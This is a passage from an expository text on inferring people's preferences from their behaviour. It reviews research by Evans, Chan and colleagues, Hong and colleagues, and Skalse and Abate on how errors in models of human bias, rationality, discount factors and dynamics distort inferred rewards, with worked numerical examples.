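The walk to the closed café shows how this works for beliefs. Suppose the observer initially thinks the woman is equally likely to want coffee or a walk, and that there is an 80 per cent chance she believes the café is open. He expects her to set out with probability 0.9 if she believes the trip will give her what she wants, and 0.1 if she doesn't. When she sets out, his probability that she wants coffee falls only from 50 to 45 per cent. If he were certain she knew the café was closed, it would fall to 10 per cent.

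She finds the door locked and goes on to another café. Suppose someone who wants coffee would do this with probability 0.9, and someone who wants a walk with probability 0.1. After seeing both actions, the flexible observer is 88 per cent sure that she wants coffee and 95 per cent sure that she had thought the first café was open. The rigid observer's confidence that she wants coffee has only returned to 50 per cent.

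Evans and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people saw the same choices as the model and inferred the chooser's preferences. Like the model, people explained the choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, reports in *AI Researcher Owain Evans* that people brought up false beliefs and time-inconsistency without prompting, and that their inferences about preferences were similar overall to the model's. Like Baker and colleagues' study of dots in mazes, the experiment gives evidence about how observers reason but does not show whether they are right. It still supports building such biases into a model, since people ordinarily take them into account when making sense of one another.

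### The price of richer models

The flexible observer at the café learned very little from the first walk, because a false belief explained it about as well as a liking for walks. Allowing for forgetting, inattention and habit would give him even more possible explanations. Often this uncertainty is correct, and the rigid observer is overconfident. But an observer who wants to help has to act on some conclusion about preferences, and each bias he adds to the model means he needs more evidence to reach one. If he allowed every possible bias, Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem would apply again, and he could conclude nothing about preferences.

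Different biases can also explain the same behaviour. Alice may have put off her paper because she misremembered the deadline as a month later, until a colleague corrected her on day 9. An observer whose model includes hyperbolic discounting but no other bias will conclude that she is impatient. He will judge how much she cares more accurately than the observer who assumes she is rational, but he may try to help by setting her a series of early deadlines when she only needed the right date.

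The observer usually needs to see the same person over a long period or under different conditions to tell such explanations apart. Steinhardt and Evans note that most available data consist of short snapshots of many different people. Suppose a website records 900 people with the same nine-day deadline, each on a single day, and finds 100 of them working. Those 100 might be the only ones who care about the task, and work on all nine days, or all 900 might care and each work on only one of the nine. A model that includes procrastination can represent both possibilities, but the website's data aren't enough to tell which is true.

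## How preference errors grow with model errors

No model of a person can include every bias that affects her, so it will always be somewhat wrong. This matters less if a smaller error in the model means a smaller error in the inferred preferences. Two papers, from 2021 and 2022, provide much of the evidence that it does, at least under some conditions. Most of this evidence comes from simulated people, because nobody can directly observe a real person's true reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that researchers could try to infer it from what she does or says, but they would then be relying on the kind of assumption they wanted to test.

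### Wrong models of simulated people

Chan and colleagues created simulated people by changing one part of Bellman's equation at a time.

| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann rationality: she sometimes picks a worse action |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Illusion of control: likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Optimism or pessimism: good or bad outcomes seem likelier than they are |
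| Size of rewards | Loss aversion: losses can weigh more than gains |
| Sum of rewards over time | Peak-seeking: she cares mostly about the best moment |
| Weight of later rewards | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting |

These people faced 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations carried a reward, and each reward could take one of four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched a person for up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to give each reward function a probability.

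Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability he gives to the true reward function, so lower is better. If he has seen nothing and considers all 64 reward functions equally likely, he scores $\log 64$, or about 4.16. Misleading evidence can make his score worse than this. For example, the observer of the peanut shopper ended up 95 per cent sure that she preferred the expensive pack. If she actually preferred the cheap one, his log loss would be about 3, compared with 0.69 if he had kept his original fifty-fifty estimate.

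In the simulations, too, an observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality, whatever the person's real bias, could do worse than one who ignored her behaviour altogether. His wrong assumption also mattered far more than which bias she had. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away for her to consider. The observer thinks she compared the two, so he concludes that the top reward can't be much larger, although it may be.

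The model of a simulated person didn't have to be exact to infer preferences better than the Boltzmann assumption did. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough, even when its assumed strength was wrong. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also gave better results than the Boltzmann assumption. Some of the simulated people planned a fixed number of steps ahead and ignored everything after that, while others had a low discount factor, so later rewards counted for gradually less. Mistaking either kind for the other did much less harm than assuming that the person wasn't short-sighted at all.

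This is encouraging for an observer who can identify a person's main bias. But a poor model could still beat an assumption that can be worse than nothing. Each simulated person also had only one bias, and the observer knew everything else about how she made decisions. A real person may be short-sighted, optimistic and forgetful at once, and these simulations didn't test how an observer would do if he modelled only one of the three.

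### How a bias can reveal preferences

An observer who models a bias correctly can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a large reward of 4 lies behind a hole in the ice, and a nearby reward is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person takes the detour to the large reward in both cases, so her route doesn't show what the nearby one is worth to her. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearby reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0, so an observer who knows how far ahead she plans can infer its value from her route.

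Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, but she dislikes departing from her preferred speed. The strength of this dislike has four possible values, which the observer initially considers equally likely. The last column converts each log loss into the single probability that the observer would have to assign to the true value to produce that loss.

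| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |
| Observer has seen nothing | 1.386 | 25% |

A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever her preference, so the observer learned almost nothing about it. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead also merged that way if she cared little about speed, but if she cared a lot, she left the road to overtake the car in front, which made her preference obvious.

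They also tried a method that returns a single estimate of the reward weights. At three steps, the estimated weights were almost exactly proportional to the true ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.940 at five steps and 0.350 at seven. However, the researchers started the search at the true weights to stop it from getting stuck, which a real observer couldn't do. More accurate weights didn't always produce better driving. On a scale where 0 means driving straight on at constant speed and 1 means driving optimally, plans based on the three-step estimate scored 0.939, while those based on the less accurate five-step estimate scored 0.981.

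In the random problems, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than he would from a rational person. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths made inference harder, so we shouldn't expect a typical bias to help. They suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. But they say that an observer needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it, while a rough one may be enough to avoid the worst mistakes.

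### Measuring the error in a model

Chan and colleagues compared a handful of wrong models. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general rule that limits the error in the inferred reward, given the error in the model. They measure model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. If she takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and the model gives it probability $q(a)$, the divergence is

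$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The model error is zero if the model is exactly right. If a person chooses A over B 88 per cent of the time and the model predicts 73 per cent, the error is about 0.067. If the model rules out something the person does, the error is infinite, as it is for the café observer who was certain that the woman would stay at home.

Hong and colleagues use two versions of this measure. The worst-case divergence is the largest divergence in any situation under any reward function. The weighted divergence uses only her true reward function and averages over situations according to how often she is in them, so it is never larger than the worst-case divergence. They use the worst-case version for their negative result and the weighted version for their positive result, which makes both results stronger.

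The reward function is described by one or more parameters $\theta$, and the error in preferences is the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$.

### A tiny error that ruins the inference

The negative theorem applies when actions are continuous, like positions on a dial. For any model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the worst-case divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

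A person sets a dial between 0 and 1. If $\theta$ is close to 0 she likes low settings, and if it is close to 1 she likes high ones. Suppose she likes low settings, but is also peculiarly attracted to one tiny interval very near the top, where each setting is a billion times as likely as the observer's model predicts. The observer sees a single setting, which happens to fall in this interval, and wrongly infers that she likes high settings.

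The interval can be so narrow that this hardly affects her overall behaviour. If it covers a trillionth of the dial, she picks a setting in it about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence is only about 0.01. Hong and colleagues rule out pure bad luck by requiring the observed action to be her single most likely one, and this action meets that requirement. But she almost never chooses from the interval, so the observer is still very unlikely to see that action.

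Hong and colleagues construct the person after choosing the data, and give her quirks at exactly the actions the observer saw. They argue that such a match is unlikely in practice, which seems right. But the theorem does rule out a guarantee that covers every possible person and every set of data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) stresses the danger more than they do, citing their paper as evidence that inferring rewards can be "highly brittle" when the model is wrong.

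### A guarantee and its assumptions

The positive theorem says that the expected squared error is at most proportional to the weighted divergence $D_w$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D_w.$$

It assumes that one set of parameters fits the data best under the true model, and that the policies are strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. With a single parameter, its second derivative is at most $-c$ everywhere.

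We can see why this helps by considering unlimited data and one parameter. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to her actions. The observer chooses $\tilde\theta$ to make $L$ as small as possible. At the true parameter, $L$ exceeds the score of a perfect model by exactly $D_w$, and no $\theta$ can beat a perfect model, so $L(\theta^*)$ is at most $D_w$ above the minimum. Log-concavity makes $L$ rise steeply on both sides of its minimum, so $\theta^*$ can't be far away:

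$$\frac{c}{2}(\theta^* - \tilde\theta)^2 \le L(\theta^*) - L(\tilde\theta) \le D_w.$$

This version needs log-concavity only for the observer's model, although Hong and colleagues assume it for the person's true policy as well.

The exponential rule for a single choice between A and B satisfies the condition over any limited range of reward gaps. If $\theta$ is the gap and $\beta = 1$, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing A. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the chooser's $\beta$ is 2, but the observer assumes it is 1. She chooses A 88 per cent of the time, so he infers a gap of 2, and the squared error is 1. If he considers only gaps from −2 to 2, $c$ is 0.105 and the theorem limits the squared error to about 1.3, close to the actual error. If he considers gaps from −5 to 5, $c$ falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to about 20, although the actual error is still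 1. The limit rises because someone with a gap of 5 already chooses A more than 99 per cent of the time, so a slightly larger gap would barely change their behaviour.

For many purposes this error doesn't matter, because it only rescales the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a wrong $\beta$ has the same effect on sequences of choices under maximum causal entropy. Partly for this reason, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to squared distance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. It can be large between reward functions that rank policies identically and small between ones that rank them in opposite orders.

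Log-concavity fails when an action is attractive at both ends of a scale but not in the middle. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best if the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10. The same could easily happen in a town. Suppose $\theta$ measures how much a woman likes quiet, from 0 to 10. If she turns south, she reaches a pub, worth 6 to her whatever $\theta$ is. If she turns north, she can choose between a library, worth $\theta$, and a nightclub, worth $10 - \theta$. The observer sees only which way she turns. With $\beta = 1$, she goes north 98 per cent of the time if $\theta$ is 0 or 10, but only 27 per cent of the time if $\theta$ is 5.

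Now suppose she hates quiet, and the nightclub at its best is very slightly better than the library at its best. An observer with an exact model would infer her preference correctly. But if his model undervalues the nightclub by 0.1, a love of quiet fits her behaviour slightly better, and he infers a $\theta$ of 10 instead of 0. The divergence is only about 0.0001, but the squared error is 100, the largest possible.

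Hong and colleagues argue that log-concavity is natural for many policies. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate won't make her switch to vanilla. This is plausible when each action leads to one thing, but less plausible when an action opens up several options, as going north does. They don't report a value of $c$ for any of the biases they test.

The condition also excludes cases where different reward functions explain the behaviour equally well even though the model is right. If the observer estimates a separate reward for every step, potential shaping changes those rewards without changing the probability of any action. The curve is then flat in that direction, so $c$ is zero and the theorem gives no limit. Hong and colleagues treat identifiability as a separate question and assume that behaviour does identify the reward. The theorem is therefore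 useful only when the observer has restricted the reward function enough for behaviour to determine it.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence itself when the person has false beliefs about the dynamics. Let $\Delta$ be the largest total difference, for any action in any situation, between the probabilities she believes in and those the observer assumes. If $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest size of a reward, then

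$$D_w \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta.$$

Take four actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a $\Delta$ of 0.01. This is a small error. For example, the observer might assume she thinks her bus is on time 50 per cent of the time, when she actually thinks it is 50.5 per cent. The limit on the divergence is

$$\frac{2 \times 4 \times 1}{0.01^2} \times 0.01 = 800.$$

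This is uninformative, because the divergence couldn't be that large anyway. With these rewards and this discount factor, the values of two actions differ by at most 200, so the divergence is below about 202 however wrong the observer is about the dynamics.

The number is so large because a discount factor of 0.99 means that she looks roughly 100 steps ahead. She may have a false belief about every one of those steps, and each false belief can change the total reward she expects by an amount that grows with how far ahead she looks. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit falls to 8. But a model with a divergence of 8 can still give her actions probabilities that are typically about 3,000 times too low.

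With a discount factor of 0.99, $\Delta$ would have to be less than one in a million to bring the limit down to 0.067. Errors about the discount factor have a similar effect. If her true discount factor is 0.98 and the observer assumes 0.99, the corresponding limit is 400.

All these numbers must then be multiplied by $2/c$, so the limit on the squared error can still be much too large to be useful, even though it is linear in the model error. Because the theorem limits the squared error, reducing the divergence to a hundredth of its value reduces the limit on the error itself only to a tenth.

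Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a related upper bound on the reward error when an observer infers rewards from a person's comparisons without seeing the situation directly. The observer estimates the hidden situation using a learned model of the world, so errors in that model can build up from step to step and distort the observer's estimate of what the person was comparing. One part of the bound shrinks as the observer collects more comparisons, but more comparisons don't remove the part that comes from errors in the model.

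Zolnouri and Cayci can stop the errors from building up only if the influence of past situations fades quickly enough. If the observations distinguish situations almost perfectly, taking the same action in any two situations must give probability distributions over the next situation that overlap by at least about 75 per cent. This would exclude many everyday problems, since where someone is now usually has a large effect on where she can be next. They tested their results only on synthetic data.

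### What happened in games

The actual error can be much smaller than the limit, so Hong and colleagues also measured the error. In their first experiments, a simulated person crosses an 8-by-4 grid. She can stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3, and 30 per cent of the time she moves in a direction she didn't choose. The observer knows all of this except the value of the goal, which he has to infer within a range of 1 to 4.

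Some of the simulated people underestimated their chance of slipping and headed for the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In each of three layouts, the observer made only small errors about the goal when a person's behaviour diverged slightly from the observer's model. The errors grew as the divergence increased, but less than proportionally.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from the flight. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft sideways, and others hadn't finished learning to fly.

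These results are the best evidence that natural biases don't behave like the quirk about the dial. But in both games the observer already knew what kind of goal the person had and only had to infer a single number. He could misjudge how far to the right a pilot wanted to land, but he couldn't conclude that she wanted to crash. With many unknown rewards, an error in the model can look like a preference in more ways.

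### Tests with people

For their last experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. The players tended not to account properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The imitation policy stood in for the true person. The observer started with a near-optimal model, and the imitation policy was gradually given a larger share in the observer's predictions. As its share grew, both the divergence and the error about the landing pad fell.

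This test moves the model directly towards the policy that produced the data, so the model is exactly right at the end. The error changed smoothly on the way, which is reassuring, but researchers who try to improve a model of people don't know which changes will make it more accurate. They might add hyperbolic discounting when the real problem is the person's false belief about gravity. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues reverse the test. They keep the near-optimal model fixed and move the simulated person from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy. The reward error again follows the divergence, but this test also uses only mixtures of the same two policies.

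In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave seven people five known reward functions to pursue on a grid with slippery controls. For each reward function, they estimated the person's $\beta$ from behaviour under the other four, then used it to infer the fifth from the person's actions. This worked better than assuming a $\beta$ of 1. The controls made mistakes common, so the amount of randomness the observer expected mattered. When the same people only had to say which of two routes was better, they made few mistakes and estimating $\beta$ helped little.

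The grid test had only seven participants and varied only one parameter of the model. Larger studies often can't show how preference errors grow with model errors. Kim and colleagues, for instance, analysed data from 99 people but didn't know the participants' true rewards.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with some of the biases from Chan and colleagues' list. Estimating $\beta$ reduced the harm from short-sightedness and peak-seeking, but not from optimism. The observer often did much worse than one who knew the real bias. With extreme optimism, no reward function made a Boltzmann-rational person behave like the simulated one. The observer could at least notice this misfit, as he could with the driver who ignored ice in Banerjee and colleagues' simulation.

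When the simulated person was extremely short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.1, Boltzmann rationality fitted her behaviour almost perfectly, so the observer had little sign that his model was wrong. He still inferred her rewards less accurately than he would have with the right model. Nearly every reward function fitted about equally well, so he could not easily tell which was right. In terms of Hong and colleagues' theorem, the curve was almost flat and $c$ was tiny, so even a very small divergence was compatible with a large error.

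Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating a person's consistency, $\beta$, does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 1 but picks B by mistake, and the observer initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer B by 1. If he assumes a $\beta$ of 5, his probability that she prefers A falls from 50 per cent to 0.7 per cent. If he assumes a $\beta$ of 0.2, it falls only to 45 per cent, which a few more choices can correct. They therefore recommend that an observer who can't estimate $\beta$ accurately err on the low side.

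## Which model errors are harmless and which are not

Two errors can change a model's predictions by the same amount but do very different amounts of harm. An observer who misjudges someone's consistency, $\beta$, by a factor of two may still learn exactly how she ranks her options, while one who misjudges her discount factor by only 0.01 may tell her to do the opposite of what she wants. Hong and colleagues' theorem limits the harm according to the size of the error, so it can't explain this difference. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate ask which kinds of error are harmless at any size.

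### What it means to tolerate an error

As before, the observer believes in a behavioural model $f$, but the person's behaviour comes from $g$. The model $f$ tolerates $g$ if, for every true reward function $R^*$, each reward function $R_H$ that the observer could infer, meaning each one with $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$, is equivalent to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate also require that the observer never see behaviour that $f$ rules out, and that any reward function he could infer be equivalent to the true one when $f$ is right. Without this last condition, $f$ could pass even if some behaviour fits non-equivalent reward functions under $f$, as long as $g$ never produces that behaviour.

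Two reward functions can be equivalent in a weaker or a stricter sense. They are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same best policies, which is enough for a helper who can always follow one of those policies. The stricter sense requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the helper has to choose among policies that fall short of the best.

Skalse and Abate prove that a model that meets the second condition tolerates exactly the behaviour it would predict for someone with an equivalent reward function. For example, if a woman is Boltzmann-rational and an observer assumes that her $\beta$ is half its true value, he will infer rewards that are twice their true size, but he will still get her ranking of policies right.

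### Noise and systematic mistakes

The table shows which errors each of the three standard models tolerates when the observer knows the dynamics and the discount factor.

| Observer's model | Best policies stay right | Whole ranking stays right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Under no error | Under no error |
| Boltzmann rationality | If every action has some chance and the best actions have the highest | Only if the error is a wrong $\beta$ |
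| Maximum causal entropy | Under a wrong $\beta$ and some other errors that are hard to describe | Only if the error is a wrong $\beta$ |

A Boltzmann observer takes whatever someone does most often in a situation to be best there, so he can identify the best action even if his model is wrong about almost everything else. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 2.2, 1 and 0 to a woman, and she picks them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. No value of $\beta$ produces these percentages, but he still sees that A is best. He would also identify the best actions if she chose more erratically at night than in the morning.

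The whole ranking of policies is harder to get right. With $\beta = 1$, the observer infers that A, B and C are worth 1.79, 1.10 and 0. This order is correct, but a policy can also choose at random, so the ranking includes gambles. A coin toss between A and C is worth 1.1 to her, more than B, but he infers that it is worth 0.90, less than B. He can avoid such errors only if her choices follow the exponential rule exactly, with the same $\beta$ in every situation.

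An observer who assumes that a person acts optimally takes every action she ever chooses to be one of the best. If he sees her pick all three available options at different times, he concludes that she is indifferent between them. His model is therefore not robust to any departure from optimal behaviour, because any departure he can explain at all leads him to misidentify her best actions.

Even confusing maximum causal entropy with Boltzmann rationality can lead an observer to infer the wrong preferences. In the earlier example of three equally good roads, an observer who assumed maximum causal entropy misread drivers who followed Boltzmann rationality. If the drivers instead follow maximum causal entropy, two-thirds of them turn right, and an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly concludes that the right-hand roads are better.

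The Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of noise, but it can't handle mistakes that someone makes more than half the time. Alice, who put off her paper until the ninth day, chose the worse action on each of the first eight. The shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts had no chance of choosing them. In both cases, the observer would be wrong to assume that the most common action is the best one.

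*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that many other models should also tolerate errors about scale. Suppose a model's predictions change smoothly with the rewards but don't depend on their scale. We could then shrink any reward function towards zero without changing the predicted behaviour, so the model would predict the same behaviour for everyone, including people with no preferences. A useful smooth model must therefore depend on scale, and an observer can get the scale wrong but still get the ranking right.

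### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove that, for very wide classes of models, an observer with the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics can't be sure of getting even the best policies right. The discount-factor result applies to any model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, as long as actions make some difference to what happens next. The dynamics result applies to any model whose predictions don't change under redistribution over next states. All three standard models belong to both classes.

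Suppose a woman is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward $R$ after 100 steps. Her discount factor is 0.98, so $R = 1/0.98^{100} \approx 7.54$. An observer who assumes 0.99 infers that $R$ is $1/0.99^{100} \approx 2.73$, which explains her indifference equally well. Now someone offers her a choice between 3 now and $R$ after 20 steps. To her, waiting is worth

$$7.54 \times 0.98^{20} \approx 5.03,$$

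so she should wait. The observer calculates

$$2.73 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 2.23$$

and advises her to take the 3.

The error is large because it compounds. Each step of delay in the original choice widens the gap between the true value and the observer's estimate by about 1 per cent. If she had been indifferent between 1 now and $R$ after 10 steps, the true value of $R$ would be 1.22 and the observer's estimate 1.11, which is close enough for most purposes. If a step is a month, the two discount factors correspond to yearly ones of about 0.78 and 0.89, and 100 steps is a little over eight years. An error of this size would be easy to make. As Skalse and Abate point out, published estimates of how fast people discount vary widely.

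In this example, a smaller error in the discount factor does less harm. An observer who assumed 0.981 would infer 6.81, about 10 per cent too low. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate supposed that, in general, a nearly correct discount factor would similarly give nearly correct best policies. Testing this required a measure of how wrong a reward function is, because under their two standards it is only right or wrong.

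### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, is misleading in the same way as Hong and colleagues' squared distance. For example, rewards of 0.01 and 0 for two options are very close to rewards of 0 and 0.01, but the preferences are opposite.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate use a measure called STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, which Skalse, Farnik and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has three steps:

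1. For each of the two reward functions, consider every version that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution, and take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by the square root of that sum, which is its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The STARC distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In a single choice, the first step subtracts the average reward from each option's reward. After the second step, the woman's true rewards for A, B and C are 0.73, −0.04 and −0.68, and the observer's estimates are 0.65, 0.11 and −0.75. The distance between them is about 0.09, so the observer narrowly fails the strict standard of ranking every policy correctly.

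The case for STARC is that it tracks how much harm a wrong reward function can do. Suppose a helper moves someone from one policy to another that the inferred reward function ranks at least as high. Regret is how much worse off the move leaves her by her true rewards, as a share of the difference between her best and worst policies. Skalse and Abate report that the largest possible regret lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. Any other measure with both bounds agrees with STARC to within constant factors. For A, B and C, the worst such move is to give her B instead of a gamble with a 61 per cent chance of A and a 39 per cent chance of C. This leaves her 0.35 worse off, which is 16 per cent of the difference between A and C.

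Skalse and Abate reject EPIC, an older and more widely used measure that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021. EPIC counts redistribution as a difference, so it can put two reward functions almost as far apart as possible even though they can't be told apart from any behaviour in that environment. An observer with a perfect model would then fail the test. This is a good reason not to use EPIC to judge inference in a single environment. But redistribution can matter when the dynamics change, so someone who plans to use the reward function elsewhere may want a measure that counts it.

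Given a distance between reward functions, Skalse and Abate say that a model tolerates an error to within $\epsilon$ if the inferred reward function is never further than $\epsilon$ from the true one. For Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, this holds exactly when the person always acts as the model predicts for some reward function within $\epsilon$ of her own. They concede that this condition is hard to interpret. To apply it to procrastination, we would have to work out which rewards would make a Boltzmann-rational person behave like Alice, then measure how far those are from Alice's own.

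### Tiny errors with large effects

Work with the new measure did not support the earlier guess about discount factors. Skalse and Abate prove that, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the observer can't be sure that the STARC distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5. They describe reward functions at that distance as nearly at right angles. Their formula gives an angle of 60 degrees, but 0.5 is still a very large error.

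The woman who chooses between a north path to a café and a south path to a park shows how this can happen. Her discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the north path is worth 182 to her and the walk home from the café −200, while the south path is worth 3 and the walk home from the park 0. An outing to the north is then worth $182 - 0.9 \times 200 = 2$ and an outing to the south is worth 3, so she prefers to go south. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 can explain her behaviour perfectly with rewards of 2 for the north path, 3 for the south path and 0 for both walks home. But with his discount factor, her true rewards make an outing to the north worth $182 - 0.89 \times 200 = 4$, which is more than the 3 for an outing to the south. The rewards he inferred therefore rank the two outings in the opposite order from her true rewards.

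The rewards he inferred happen to give the right answer when we compare the outings using her discount factor. But he could equally have inferred −176 for the north path and 200 for the walk home from the café. These rewards fit her behaviour just as well, because they make this outing worth 2 with a discount factor of 0.89. With her discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 4, and north wrongly comes out best.

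A smaller error about the discount factor does the same damage only when rewards are larger in magnitude. If the observer is wrong by 0.001, her reward for the walk home from the café has to be below −1,000 to reverse the ranking. The theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards, so such a case always exists.

The theorem also uses the same discount factor to evaluate both reward functions. An observer who plans with the same wrong discount factor he used for inference is safer than the theorem implies. If he correctly assumes Boltzmann rationality and stays in the same environment, he will plan to do whatever the person he observed does most often, which is also best for her. The errors in his inference and planning stop cancelling when he faces a new choice, such as the offer of $R$ after 20 steps, or when he corrects the discount factor without inferring the rewards again.

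Wrong dynamics cause the same trouble. Skalse and Abate give the example of a character on a slippery grid. When she tries to go right, she moves straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives her 1 for each of these moves, and another gives her −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both give her 1 on average, so we can't tell them apart from her behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid she always moves straight, and only the first reward function makes it worth going right.

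A slippery grid differs greatly from a dry one, but even a small error in the dynamics is harmful if the rewards are large. Suppose a commuter knows that her bus is on time 50 per cent of the time, while an observer thinks it is on time 51 per cent of the time. If being on time is worth 4 to her and being late is worth 0, the trip is worth 2 on average, but the observer would calculate 2.04. If being on time is worth 52 and being late is worth −48, the trip is still worth 2, but he would calculate 3.

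### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that small errors in a model's predictions guarantee small errors in the inferred rewards if and only if the model predicts sufficiently different behaviour for any two reward functions that are far apart. They also show that no model whose predictions change smoothly with the rewards meets this condition under STARC, which rules out both exponential models.

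Suppose someone chooses A over B 50.1 per cent of the time, but a small error in the observer's model leads him to put the figure at 49.9 per cent. He concludes that she prefers B, and the STARC distance is 1, the largest possible. He could make the same mistake with a perfect model, since he would need to see about a million choices to be confident that she chooses A more than half the time.

If she chooses A 50.1 per cent of the time, she is almost indifferent, so getting B instead hardly matters to her. STARC treats the mistake as a complete reversal because its second step rescales every preference to the same size, however weak it was. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in their longer paper that its proof shows a problem only for reward functions very close to zero, which they expect to be unlikely.

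Skalse and Abate show that requiring large rewards doesn't solve the problem. It remains even if every reward function has the same length, because large rewards can cancel out, as they do for the woman who gains 182 on the way to the café and loses 200 on the way home. It does help to limit the length of the reward function after STARC's first step, which removes the rewards that cancel. If this length has both a lower and an upper limit, a Boltzmann observer with the right $\beta$ is guaranteed that, for any reward error he is willing to accept, a small enough change in behaviour will keep his error within it. He needs the upper limit because people with very strong preferences almost always choose the best option, so they all behave alike. He still can't tell from the guarantee whether a realistic error in his model of behaviour is small enough.

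### Why Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful result

Hong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model, while Skalse and Abate proved that arbitrarily small errors in a model can cause large errors in the rewards. These results are compatible because the two papers measure different things and allow different reward functions.

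The choice of distance explains part of the disagreement. A wrong $\beta$ can produce a large error in Hong and colleagues' measure, the squared distance between parameters, but no error under STARC. When a person is almost indifferent, the error is tiny under squared distance but the largest possible under STARC. STARC is better for deciding whether a ranking is right, but the distance between parameters is more sensible for weak preferences, provided the observer knows the scale.

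Another major difference is that Hong and colleagues assume a single set of parameters fits the behaviour best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. The rival reward functions for the two paths fit the woman's behaviour equally well, so this assumption rules them out. Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity opaque and mostly unexamined. This is slightly harsh, since Hong and colleagues give an intuitive argument for it.

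The most important difference is the size of the rewards. Hong and colleagues' limit on the damage from wrong beliefs about the dynamics is proportional to the largest reward multiplied by the error in the probabilities. Likewise, in the bus example, the error in the value of the trip is the difference in reward between being on time and being late, multiplied by 0.01. Because Hong and colleagues hold the largest reward fixed, the damage shrinks with the error. It never disappears in Skalse and Abate's analysis, because they let the rewards grow as the error shrinks.

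Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results. In an extreme case from their first paper, the observer knows that the person cares about only one step, such as arriving at a goal. The discount factor then has no effect on which policies are best, so he can safely get it wrong. But a restriction helps only if her true reward function satisfies it, and even then the error can be large. In the example with a delay of 100 steps, the observer had to infer only one number, and his estimate was still little more than a third of the true value.

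Skalse and Abate count a model as failing if it goes wrong for even one possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues' positive theorem limits the expected error for a given person. Skalse and Abate suggest a way to make their analysis less strict. Suppose the observer can name a set of reward functions that contains the true one with 95 per cent probability, and he always picks his answer from that set if he can. If his model's error is harmless for every reward function in the set, his answer will be close to the true one at least 95 per cent of the time.

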